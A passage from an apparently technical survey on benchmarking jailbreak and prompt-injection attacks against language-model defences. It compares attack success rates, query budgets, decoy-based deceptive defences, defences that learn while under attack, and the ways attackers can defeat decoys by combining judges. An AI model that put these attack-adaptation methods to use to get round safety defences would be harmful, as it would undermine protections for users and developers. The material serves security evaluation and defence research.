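| Prompt Sandwiching | 21%, 95% | 25%, 100% | 4%, 99% | 0%, 69% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0%, 71% | 1%, 61% | 0%, 64% | 0%, 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0%, 89% | 23%, 95% | 0%, 84% | 0%, 71% |

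The jump from 1% to 99% occurred with Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model already trained to resist prompt injection, so the 1% reflects both defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly affected even the fixed attack.

GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard held up better than the headline result from Nasr and colleagues suggests. They conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. However, the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and say that its results vary considerably between runs. They expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this.

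They also left out defences that make the agent plan all its actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack is guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences work only for some tasks, but leaving them out means the results don't show that every type of defence fails against an adaptive attacker.

### Feedback and inside knowledge

The search attack partly satisfies COCO's rule that an algorithm may adapt during a run but may not start with information about the function. Nasr and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and much of the attack's adaptation came from the target model's responses.

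Other parts of the study break the rule deliberately. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methodology section of each defence's paper, and Nasr and colleagues designed its scoring function separately for each defence. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Reading the paper took no target calls, so a call budget would not account for this advantage.

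Giving the attacker this advantage is reasonable in a security test. Auguste Kerckhoffs's long-standing principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. But the advantage makes a comparison of attack methods hard to interpret, since a method may have won only because its designers knew more about the defence.

### Comparing attacks and testing defences

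Suppose attack A succeeds on 90% of requests under defence 1 and 10% under defence 2, while attack B does the reverse. Both attacks average 50% across the two defences, so neither is the better general method. But both defences are weak, because an attacker who knows which one is in place can choose the attack that succeeds on 90% of requests.

A comparison of attack methods can use an average like this, provided that all the methods face the same defences with the same resources. A test of a defence needs the maximum:

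measured weakness of a defence = highest success rate of any attack tried against it.

Trying another attack can raise this number but never lower it. The researchers can therefore use a different attack for each defence and stop once one has clearly worked. Nasr and colleagues' results answer the question about defences, but they don't show whether search is more efficient than reinforcement learning, because the two methods were mostly tested on different defences.

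### The dispute over unlimited budgets

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers should test a defence against the strongest possible attacker, without artificially limiting the attacker's computation. They want to know whether a defence works, and they leave to future research how efficiently someone could break it. They accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but they don't think it provides that kind of security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

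Ehghaghi and colleagues, who measure attacks in units of computation, disagree about the goal. They think defenders should aim to raise the minimum effort an attack requires until it deters realistic attackers, since a defender who can't prevent every attack can still make attacks harder. Security engineers have long rated systems by their *work factor*, the effort needed to break them. Real attackers have limited budgets and may give up if an attack takes more effort than it is worth to them.

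This is a sensible aim, but measuring that minimum requires adaptive attacks. If the most efficient attack in a test needs 1,000 units of computation, the true minimum is at most 1,000, and a new attack might need only 20. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three existing attacks and acknowledge that attacks adapted to a defence would probably tighten their estimates.

They also attribute the overestimates that Nasr and colleagues exposed to incomplete accounting of costs. The query counts suggest instead that the attacks' main advantage was that they could respond to the defence. Against Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the median successful search took only 37 queries. That figure understates the total work, because each query also involved the attacker's own models, but the search didn't need an enormous number of attempts.

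Some defences did increase the budget needed for the search. *TRACE* (2026) offers a way to measure this by dividing the average budget used per request by the success rate, as in COCO's average runtime (ART), and then dividing the defended model's result by the undefended model's. A ratio of 5 would mean a success takes five times as much budget with the defence in place.

Nasr and colleagues don't report the averages needed for this ratio, but their failed searches give a lower bound on the average number of queries per success against a defence. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% of searches used 800 queries without success, which adds 0.29 × 800 / 0.71, or about 327 queries, to that average. Without a defence, every search succeeded, with a median of 13 queries.

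The reported median of 46 queries for PIGuard leaves out failed searches, so it misses most of this increase. The problem is worse on GPT-5 Mini, where the reported median with PIGuard is 82 queries. Fewer than half of those searches succeeded, so the median over all of them must be above 800.

A cost ratio should also be reported with a measure of usefulness, because a defence that blocked every input would make the cost of a successful attack infinite but leave the model unusable. PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

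### Work done before the first counted call

A budget per request can easily leave out the work of adapting an attack, such as reading about the defence, designing a scoring function, tuning settings or training an attacker model. AI agents that write attack algorithms also use computation on versions that nobody uses. He et al. note that testing attacks with the same requests and judges doesn't equalise their resources, though their protocol does count warm-up calls to the target model.

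If development takes D calls and each request then takes c calls, the average over n requests is

calls per request = D/n + c.

Suppose method A needs no development and uses 30 calls per request, while method B needs 2,000 development calls and then 5 per request. Both eventually break every request. A averages 30 calls per request regardless of the number of requests, while B averages 205 over 10 requests and 7 over 1,000. Their averages are equal at 2,000 / (30 − 5) = 80 requests.

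The right value of n depends on the attacker, so the size of a benchmark is a poor guide to it. An attacker with a single goal may make only one request, while someone selling access to a jailbreak may make thousands. If the developer fixes the weakness after 50 requests, method B never recovers its development cost. Papers should therefore report D and c separately and let readers choose n.

### Learning from one request to the next

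Some methods keep learning while researchers test them. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, start with a library of 16 reusable ways to rewrite a request. Their system attacks requests one after another and remembers how well each rewriting method has worked on each category of harm. It ranks the methods by

score = average judge score + 0.45 × √(log N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried a method in that category and N is the total number of tries there. The second term favours methods that it has seldom tried. Suppose N is 100 and judge scores run from 0 to 1. A method with an average of 0.6 over 20 tries scores 0.82, while one with an average of 0.4 over four tries scores 0.88 and goes first.

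Wen and colleagues compared this ordering with a random ordering of the same 16 methods, with at most 10 target calls per request. Averaged over eight target models, the learned ordering raised the success rate from 63.9% to 72.0% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and from 60.7% to 68.1% on HarmBench. It also reduced the average number of calls on AdvBench from 5.98 to 4.14.

On AdvBench, Wen and colleagues' method beat TAP, the tree-search attack, only when it carried knowledge between requests. It scored slightly above TAP's 70.9% with the learned ordering but well below it with the random one. On HarmBench, it beat TAP, which scored 54.6%, with either ordering.

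In a second stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyses the failures and writes new rewriting methods, which the system tries on the unsolved requests. This raises the total budget from 10 to 30 target calls. On AdvBench, the average success rate over five target models rose by 17.5 points, from 56.7% to 74.2%. Part of this gain may come from the extra calls, since TAP gained 12.3 points on the same models when its budget rose from 10 to 30. TAP also finished slightly ahead, at 75.1%.

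Wen and colleagues report that the second stage adds 0.23 analysis calls and 0.23 writing calls per request, which would come to about 120 calls of each kind over AdvBench's 520 requests. These calls go to a much stronger model than the Qwen2.5-7B that writes prompts for the competing methods. The figures also leave out the work of building the original library. The method may still be efficient, because in this comparison it made 7.6 attacker calls per request, while TAP made about 102.

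Learning across requests also breaks COCO's assumption that runs are independent. The runtime on the 300th request depends on the previous 299, so simulating restarts by drawing runs at random no longer makes sense. Researchers could count one pass through the whole request set as a single run, then repeat it with an empty memory and a different request order each time.

### Scheduling a fixed library

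*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the attacks fixed and studies only the order in which to try them. It uses 30 attacks that *Jailbreak Foundry* reproduced from published papers. The scheduler makes at most five attempts on each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and chooses the order before it starts on a request.

The simplest scheduler ranks the attacks by their past success rates on 50 other requests. Against GPT-5.2, it succeeded on 77% of requests within five attempts, compared with 19% for a random order. But measuring those rates takes 1,500 runs if each of the 30 attacks runs once per request, while the test used 260 attempts. Including the 1,500 runs, the scheduler took about 23 attempts per success, almost the same as the random order's 24.

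The comparison again depends on the number of requests. If the success rates stayed the same, the ranked order would take about 198 attempts per success over 10 requests and 5 over 1,000, while the random order would take 24 in both cases.

Another scheduler, Thompson sampling, learns during the test instead of beforehand. Before each request, it draws a plausible success rate for every attack from the results so far, then tries the attacks with the highest draws. Starting with no past results, it succeeded on 64% of requests to GPT-5.2 within five attempts, compared with 77% for the ranking, but it took fewer than five attempts per success and needed no preparation.

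Past results become less reliable when the defence changes. Adding the safety classifier Llama Guard to GPT-5.2 cut the success rate of the fixed ranking from 77% to 19%. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. A scheduler that also used descriptions of the attacks and feedback from earlier requests reached 34.6%.

An outdated ranking explains only part of the fall, because even the best scheduler did much worse with the filter than without it (34.6% against 79.8%). The filter made this library of attacks less effective within five attempts. An attacker could still write a new attack for the filter, whereas a scheduler can only choose among existing attacks.

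*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* handles learning across requests more carefully than most comparisons. It measures past success rates on separate requests, clears what the scheduler has learned before each test, and runs the learning schedulers with five request orders. Changing the order moved Thompson sampling's five-attempt success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, so a small lead in a single order could come from the order alone.

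### Why people and programs don't share a unit

In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the search attack succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries.

Comparing the search attack with the human participants sets one run of a program against the best result from a crowd. Usually, fewer than 500 people tried each scenario, though still many. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeded. Counting only the successful person's queries leaves out everyone else's. Among the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search attack beat the other two.

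Query count is an awkward measure of effort, even for one person. Someone may think for an hour before submitting one prompt, while a program may submit hundreds in that time. Participants also differed in skill and spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. Prize money isn't a good substitute because it doesn't measure the work of people who won nothing.

The competition's scoring rules also affected the number of attempts. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so people had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions after succeeding. The share of successful submissions therefore doesn't measure how hard it was to find the first success. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, but Spotlighting may not have made the model weaker, since different people could have submitted different numbers of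 prompts to the two versions.

A fairer comparison would give individuals and programs the same working time and information, and include every participant's results. It could report working hours, target calls and computation separately. Taking the best result from a crowd is still appropriate for testing whether a defence holds, because one success reveals a weakness.

### What a fixed suite can still show

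A fixed set of attacks can show that a defence is weak, but can't prove that it is strong. Timm and colleagues leave adaptive attacks out of their leaderboard, and they describe passing their test as a minimal standard that doesn't guarantee security.

The gap between the random and expert-chosen combinations shows how much a fixed suite's results can depend on who assembles it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of the 500 expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 18 of the 1,000 random ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted both sets, with no universal jailbreaks even among the expert combinations, but an attack built specifically for them might succeed.

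The random set was a better guide to where the vulnerable models were weakest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the ten combinations of model and domain fell in nearly the same order of average success rate on the random and expert sets (rank correlation 0.93). A cheap suite may therefore help a developer decide which domains to work on first, even if it greatly underestimates what a skilled attacker can do.

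Fixed suites are also useful for checking whether a new version of a model has become better or worse, because both versions face the same attacks. The expert set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but there was no improvement in the other four domains. The developer could have trained the newer model against those attacks, though, so a better score is more convincing if the model also resists new ones.

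## Defences that give false signs of success

A COCO function returns its true value, apart from random noise in one suite. An attack on a language model may receive false feedback, because a developer can deliberately make the target model's responses misleading.

ProAct, the defence in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak*, responds to suspected attacks with harmless text made to look like a successful jailbreak. If the attacker's judge classifies this text as a success, the automated search stops without finding a real one.

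### How ProAct works

ProAct has three components, all language models. The first reads the conversation and decides whether the user's intent is malicious. If it isn't, the user gets the target model's ordinary answer. Otherwise, the second component writes a decoy. It receives a short topic label, such as "hacking", instead of the request, which lowers the risk that it writes something harmful. Some decoys present a meaningless string, such as a series of emoji, as detailed encoded instructions. The third component stands in for the attacker's judge, which the developer can't see. If the third component rates the decoy as safe, it gives its reasons and the second component tries again.

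The researchers tested ProAct on six target models, including Vicuna-13B and GPT-4.1-mini. They attacked the models with PAIR, TAP, another single-prompt method called DAGR, and X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation. The requests came from HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench, a set based on regulations and company policies. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna on AdvBench fell the most, from 94% to 2%. The table gives success rates against Qwen2.5-32B, without ProAct and then with it.

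| Attack | HarmBench | AdvBench | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46%, 1% | 80%, 4% | 76%, 2% |
| TAP | 67%, 1% | 94%, 6% | 87%, 2% |
| DAGR | 85%, 48% | 98%, 46% | 92%, 32% |
| X-Teaming | 99%, 53% | 100%, 60% | 95%, 75% |

ProAct nearly eliminates PAIR and TAP, but X-Teaming still succeeds on more than half of the requests.

The researchers also ran the intent detector with ordinary refusals instead of decoys, which separates the effect of the decoys from that of detection. On 3,817 AIR-Bench requests to GPT-OSS-20B, X-Teaming succeeded 88.7% of the time with no defence, 86.6% with refusals and 29.7% with decoys, so most of the reduction came from the decoys. The other baselines were a system prompt reminder to respond responsibly and AutoDefense, which filters the model's output. Adding ProAct to either one further lowered the success rates of DAGR and X-Teaming. With AutoDefense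 and ProAct together, X-Teaming succeeded on at most 4% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini in each of the four sets.

It isn't entirely clear how the researchers counted successes. They say the rates come from the attack programs' own reports, but a program that accepted a decoy would report a success. They presumably reclassified those runs, since they separately measured the share of successful defences that ended with the attack accepting a decoy. On AIR-Bench, that share ranged from 29% to 95%, depending on the attack and the target model.

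### The attacker's judge as the point of failure

Soosahabi and Namsani explain why decoys work by calculating how often a response that the attacker's judge accepts is a real success. Let q be the chance that a call produces a real success. With the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR), Bayes' theorem gives

share of accepted responses that are real = q × TPR / [q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR].

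Suppose 2% of calls produce a real success and the judge accepts 90% of those successes. In 1,000 calls there are 20 real successes, of which the judge accepts 18. If it also accepts 1% of the 980 failures, that adds about 10 false successes, and 65% of the accepted responses are real. If decoys raise that false-positive rate to 30%, there are 294 false successes, so only 6% of the accepted responses are real and the attacker has to find those 18 among 312.

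An attacker who can check only K accepted responses then has a limited chance of finding a real one, however many calls the search makes. If v is the share that are real,

chance of a verified success ≤ 1 − (1 − v)^K.

With v at 5.8%, the limit on the attacker's chance of success is 5.8% for one check, 26% for five and 95% for 50. Ordinary refusals impose no such limit in the worst case Soosahabi and Namsani consider, where every response that gets past the defence is harmful and the attacker's judge recognises every refusal. The chance of success then approaches 100% as the number of calls grows. With decoys, the constraint on the attacker is the number of checks rather than the number of calls.

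A false-positive rate of 30% is modest for this kind of defence. Soosahabi and Namsani built a decoy generator, CMPE (Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement), which opens in a cooperative tone, expands a shuffled version of the request into harmless text, and ends with a follow-up question. They ran six judges on its decoys for 500 AdvBench requests. HarmBench's classifier wrongly classified 43% of the decoys as successful attacks, and Llama Guard 3 did so for 98%.

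### Claimed and verified success

Soosahabi and Namsani also ran complete attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Llama Guard 3 screened the target model's responses, and the defence replaced those it flagged with either a refusal or a decoy. The table gives the results for Vicuna-13B. A claimed success is one that the attacker's judge accepted. They checked the claimed successes with two other language models and settled disagreements by hand. Decoys confirmed to be harmless skipped this check and were counted as false successes.

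| Attack | Defence's reply | Claimed successes | Verified successes | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Refusal | 23 | 10 | 37.5 |
| GPTFuzzer | Decoy | 48 | 0 | 6.8 |
| PAIR | Refusal | 8 | 5 | 45.4 |
| PAIR | Decoy | 43 | 0 | 20.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Refusal | 6 | 3 | 18.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Decoy | 5 | 0 | 19.2 |

(AutoDAN-Turbo's iterations are longer rounds, with a maximum of 20. The other two attacks had a maximum of 50.)

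Each attack now needs two anytime profiles, one for claimed successes and one for verified successes. With decoys, GPTFuzzer's claimed curve rises quickly to 96%, while its verified curve stays at zero. The attack's average runtime (ART) per claimed success falls from about 82 iterations to 7, so a benchmark that counted claimed successes would make the attack appear more than 11 times as efficient because of the defence. The ART per verified success was 188 iterations with refusals and is undefined with decoys, because there were no verified successes.

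The zeros don't show that the target model became harder to break, because with decoys GPTFuzzer stopped after only 340 iterations over all 50 requests. At its earlier rate of one verified success per 188 iterations, we would expect 1.8 successes, with about a 16% chance of none. This estimate is rough because the success rate may change during a run, but it fits the theory that decoys hide real successes without making them rarer.

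AutoDAN-Turbo, by contrast, rarely stopped early on Vicuna. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the decoys corrupted the scores AutoDAN-Turbo uses to choose strategies. That is plausible, but the difference between three successes and none, each out of 50 requests, could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24).

Other deceptive defences try to prolong attacks. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four cooperating agents that delay a suspected attacker with vague answers, offer useless suggestions, and adjust their tactics as the conversation continues. It counts attackers' wasted resources as a benefit and reports a 149% increase in its measure of this waste. An attack may therefore leave some of its budget unused because it was efficient or because a decoy ended it, and may use the full budget because the target model resisted or because the defence kept the attacker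 busy.

Verification also requires a judge that can recognise decoys. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train the target model itself so that when a jailbreak gets through, the answer is more likely to be a useless decoy. Standard judges often rate such answers as harmful, and a benchmark using one of these judges would then count them as successful attacks. Simko and colleagues therefore add a more capable judge, instructed to look for usable guidance and reject decoys.

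### When to stop a run

A benchmark can stop a run when the attacker's judge accepts a response, or continue until the evaluator's judge confirms a success. The table compares these rules using the same example, with a 2% chance of a real success per call, a judge that catches 90% of real successes, and a limit of 100 calls per request. It also includes an attacker who can check five responses before giving up. The comparison assumes the evaluator checks every accepted response and never makes a mistake. Each cell gives the verified success rate and the average number of calls per request.

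| Stopping rule | Refusals (1% false positives) | Decoys (30% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| First response the attacker's judge accepts | 60.9%, 33.8 calls | 5.8%, 3.2 calls |
| First confirmed success, or five failed checks | 83.7%, 46.5 calls | 25.7%, 14.3 calls |
| First success the evaluator confirms | 83.7%, 46.5 calls | 83.7%, 46.5 calls |

Decoys cut verified success from 61% to 6% under the first rule, while claimed success rises from 94% to nearly 100%. They provide no protection under the last rule, because the evaluator's judge identifies each decoy and the attack continues. A real attacker wouldn't automatically have that help.

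Each rule suits a different attacker. One trusts the judge completely, and the other can check any number of responses. Under both rules, a verified success takes 1 / 0.018, or about 56 calls, whether the defence replies with refusals or decoys. But the number of checks per verified success rises from 1.5 with refusals to 17 with decoys. A benchmark for these defences should therefore report checks separately from calls and show verified success under several limits on checks.

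This affects Fair-ASR's protocol, which stops a run when the benchmark's judge accepts a response. If the judge accepts decoys, the measured success rate is too high. If it rejects them, the attacker is spared from having to tell decoys from real successes. Continuing a run after a false success corrects for accidental judge errors, but here it would remove the defence's main effect from the measurement.

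The example leaves out how false feedback affects the search itself. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) study a defence that rewrites the target model's responses so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to a judge. X-Teaming normally keeps refining a prompt until its score beats the best so far, so an inflated early score can misdirect it. When Gong and colleagues rewrote only the first response in each conversation, X-Teaming succeeded much less often against GPT-4o. They attribute this to later prompts building on a harmless response that the judge had overrated. If they are right, unlimited checking would not necessarily restore an attack's original success rate.

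### False scores from image classifiers

Image classifiers can give an attack false feedback through their scores. A score-based attack makes small changes to an image and measures the *margin*, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier makes a mistake once the margin falls below zero, so the attack usually keeps only changes that lower the margin.

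*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) leaves the classifier's answer unchanged but alters the margin that the attacker sees. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and each interval into narrow strips. In every other strip, the reported margin rises as the true margin rises, and in the remaining strips it falls. With the paper's settings, a change to the image that lowers the true margin from 4.5 to 3.1 raises the reported margin from 0.45 to 0.87, so an attack would undo the change even though it was real progress.

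This defence misleads even an optimiser that only compares points, because it changes their ranking. Averaging repeated scores doesn't help either, since the same image always gets the same score.

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 2,500 queries per photograph. They tried the standard attack and three variants meant to cope with false scores. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, WideResNet-50, under each attack. AAA is an earlier defence that makes the reported margin rise within each interval as the true margin falls.

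| Attack | No defence | AAA (linear version) | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accepts half of the worse scores | 36.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

AAA fails when the attack reverses direction, but Dashed Line Defense doesn't. Dashed Line Defense does worst against simulated annealing, which accepts worse scores with a changing probability and so can escape some of the traps. Accuracy falls from 72.3% to 60.9%, compared with the undefended classifier's worst result of 1.6%. On the other two classifiers, annealing lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with the standard attack.

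These attacks account for deception in general but don't use the defence's formula, which appears to have a serious weakness. Within each interval, the two kinds of strip produce separate ranges of reported margins, so anyone who knew the defence's settings could calculate the true margin exactly. Dashed Line Defense would then fail the test that Nasr and colleagues favour, in which the attacker knows how the defence works.

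Fu and colleagues do identify a similar weakness in a randomised version, which chooses between a high and a low value each time. An attacker can repeat a query until both values appear, so they recommend the deterministic version. They calculate that seeing both values takes five queries on average when the two are equally likely, but it should take three, as with tossing a coin until both sides have come up.

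### Attackers who expect decoys

Repeating a query is much less useful against text decoys, because a judge may accept a decoy every time. Soosahabi and Namsani warned PAIR's judge about cooperative but useless replies, and required two of three repeated responses to pass before the attack could stop. Verified successes rose from 0 to 2 out of 50, compared with 5 for the same attack against refusals. Of the 37 claimed successes, 35 were still decoys. The difference between 2 and 5 is too small to show that decoys still protect better than refusals (p ≈ 0.44).

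Combining judges worked better in simulation. An attack that accepted responses scored above 0.7 by at least three of six judges accepted 71% of decoys and missed 3% of harmful responses. Requiring four judges and a score above 0.9 cut accepted decoys to 8% but raised missed harmful responses to 18%. Soosahabi and Namsani present this as a trade-off, though it looks like a good one for the attacker. With five checks, the stricter rule raises the upper limit on verified success from 29% to 88% if the defence's detector misses 5% of harmful responses, and from 7% to 39% if it misses 1%. A defence with good decoys therefore still needs a good detector.

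A more capable judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full compliance, GPT-4.1-mini gave ProAct's decoys an average score of 4.80, and GPT-5 gave them 4.52.

All of this assumes that success is hard to check. Soosahabi and Namsani note that deception may not work when an attacker can test the result directly, for instance by trying a stolen key. The same applies to some prompt injections, since an attacker who receives the private data doesn't need a judge to confirm that the attack worked.

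### What decoys cost ordinary users

Wrongly flagging an innocent request does more harm when the defence responds with a decoy than when it refuses. Someone who is refused can rephrase or look elsewhere, but someone who gets a plausible, useless answer may rely on it. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of innocent ones. By the same formula as for the attacker's judge, about 92% of decoys would go to innocent users. A defence could reduce this share by waiting for repeated malicious prompts before it sends decoys, as Soosahabi and Namsani propose.

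There is little evidence on this drawback. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* reports that ProAct lowered scores by at most two percentage points on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions on matters like length and format. A detector is unlikely to flag such requests, so the test doesn't show what would happen when a nurse asks about overdoses or a programmer asks about malware. ProAct also required extra computation, adding about 374 input tokens and 3 output tokens to an ordinary request, compared with 1,476 and 814 for a malicious one.

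Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study ordinary users, and they accept that a chatbot may sometimes need to refuse clearly as a warning. They think decoys may be better suited to automated systems, where no person reads the reply.

Decoys can also be dangerous in themselves. Soosahabi and Namsani used a model that had been modified to suppress its refusals. When they asked it to write misleading answers, some of the answers were genuinely harmful. Simko and colleagues train their model to prefer a useless answer to a harmful one, but they still penalise both, because teaching a model to fool safety judges might make it less safe in other ways.

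## Defences that learn while under attack

A decoy can mislead an attack without changing the target model's chance of giving a harmful answer. A responsive target adapts to the queries it receives, which changes that chance and leaves COCO's protocol with no fixed function to measure. One recent defence learns from the prompts it blocks, and another learns from the attacks that get through.

### Learning from blocked prompts

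The defence in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* puts a small language model in front of the target model to rewrite every prompt. The researchers first train this rewriter to recover the plain harmful request from a jailbreak prompt. They then train it to produce rewrites that the target model refuses if the request is harmful and answers well if it is harmless.

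The rewriter keeps training during use, updating after every five inputs. If the target model's response contains any of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make refusal more likely next time. An iterative attack sends many near-copies of one prompt, which could push the rewriter too far in one direction, so the system keeps only 1% of the part of each update that repeats recent ones. Without this damping, attack success on Llama 3 was 10.9 percentage points higher.

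The researchers tested five iterative attacks. For each test, they left that attack out of the rewriter's earlier training. The table gives success rates on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with Llama Guard as the judge. The third column shows the best of five existing prompt-rewriting defences against each attack.

| Attack | No defence | Best existing defence | Rewriter, no updates | Rewriter, with updates |
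|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 92% | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 48% | 51% | 33% |
| PAIR | 98% | 66% | 61% | 31% |
| TAP | 91% | 58% | 45% | 32% |
| LLMStinger | 99% | 68% | 62% | 36% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of learning during the test, which lowers success by 13 to 30 points.

Much of this gain probably comes from what the rewriter learned on earlier requests, rather than from earlier calls in the same attack. PAIR sends at most 20 prompts per request, enough for about four updates, while the rewriter keeps learning through a shuffled test set of about 2,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless prompts. Updating also helped against two attacks that don't iterate. If these attacks send one prompt per request, the defence can only have learned from earlier requests.

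### Learning from successful attacks

SED, the system in *Self-Evolving Defense*, stores written rules in a memory and doesn't change the target model's weights. After each episode, a judge reads the whole exchange. If the judge finds harm, the system writes up to three rules that describe the warning signs and the right response, and files them with related rules. It doesn't store refused or harmless exchanges. For later requests, it retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the target model's instructions.

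SED therefore becomes stronger after an attack succeeds and stays nearly the same after one fails. The rewriter learns from failed attacks instead.

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests with no defence, 79.7% against the best of four static defences and 17.8% against SED. X-Teaming succeeded on 50%, 35.2% and 7.8% in the same three conditions. SED's advantage over the static defences was smaller on models that were already harder to attack. On GLM-5.2, for example, X-Teaming succeeded on 10.1% of requests against the best static defence and 8.5% against SED.

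SED starts each benchmark with an empty memory, so results change over time in a way these averages don't show. In one stream of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10, which were the earliest requests and a few isolated later ones. A stream of only 20 requests would probably have given a much higher success rate.

COCO's average runtime (ART) has the same problem. The ten successes took 10.9 iterations on average, so if every failure used the attack's full stated budget of 50 iterations, ART was about 461 iterations per success. Another 100 requests without a success would raise it to about 961, so the result depends on when the researchers stopped.

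In a control experiment, X-Teaming attacked GLM-5.2 through a stream of HarmBench requests. The success rate over the stream was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% when SED stopped updating its memory after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when it kept updating. Most of the protection therefore came from what SED learned in the first 100 requests.

Learning from ordinary traffic can also make a defence less useful. The judge marked suspicious-looking steps in some of the AgentHarm benchmark's legitimate tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks. The score on legitimate tasks was 66.9% without SED's memory, 64.7% with a frozen set of rules and 63.1% when SED kept learning. The mix of requests in a test can therefore affect both the defence's strength and its usefulness.

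### A chance of success that falls with each call

Suppose every call to a fixed target model has a 5% chance of success. By the formula for repeated attempts, 100 calls then have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that the defence learns from each failed call, so the chance falls by a tenth each time, from 5% to 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. The formula becomes

chance of success within N calls = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.05 × 0.9) × … × (1 − 0.05 × 0.9^(N−1)).

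However long the attack continues, the chances of success on each call add up to at most 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The overall chance of success is therefore below 50%, and it approaches 39.8% as the number of calls grows.

| Calls | Fixed target | Learning target, never reset | Learning target, reset every 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 40 | 87.1% | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39.8% | 89.2% |

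COCO simulates restarts by chaining separate runs. Applied to a set of 20-call runs, this would produce the last column, which is right for an attacker who can reset the defence to its starting state but far too high for one who can't. The same runs give an ART of 42 calls, but without resets the expected runtime is infinite, because 60% of attacks never succeed.

Whether an attacker can reset the defence depends on where the defence stores what it has learned. An attacker could escape a memory tied to one user by opening a new account, but this would not reset a rewriter that serves all users.

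The order in which researchers test attack methods also affects the results. Suppose they run two identical attacks on the same request without a reset, and the first fails for 20 calls. The second then starts with a 0.6% chance per call and has a 5.2% chance of succeeding within its own 20 calls, compared with the 36.0% chance the first had before it began. A benchmark would rank one far above the other even though they are the same attack.

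The order of requests can have a similar effect. With SED, a successful attack on one request may protect similar later requests, so reversing the list could change both which attacks succeed and how many.

The anytime profile still works if every run starts from the same state and researchers leave out simulated restarts. They can't use it to predict results beyond the longest run, or against a defence that has already seen other attacks.

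### When the provider suspends the account

Suspending an account is a more abrupt response, after which the chance of success on that account is zero. A suspended run stops because of its prompts, unlike a run that reaches the experimenter's call limit. Statisticians call ending a run this way *informative censoring*, because the reason observation ends is related to the result they want to measure.

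In a made-up example, each call by a bold attack has a 4% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting the account suspended. A cautious attack has a 2% chance of each. Both attacks continue until they succeed or the account is suspended.

| | Bold attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success before suspension | 16.7% | 50% |
| Calls per success | 25 | 50 |
| Accounts per success | 6 | 2 |

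With one account each, the cautious attack is three times as likely to succeed as the bold one. If researchers treated the suspended runs as merely unfinished, they would instead estimate that the bold attack succeeds 98% of the time within 100 calls and the cautious one 87%.

ART ranks the bold attack ahead because it adds no calls for restarting after a failed run. If a new account counts as C calls, the bold attack needs 25 + 6C calls per success and the cautious one needs 50 + 2C, so the bold attack needs fewer only if C is below 6.25. A benchmark that includes suspension should therefore count accounts as well as calls, and record suspension and reaching the call limit as separate outcomes.

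### Policy regret

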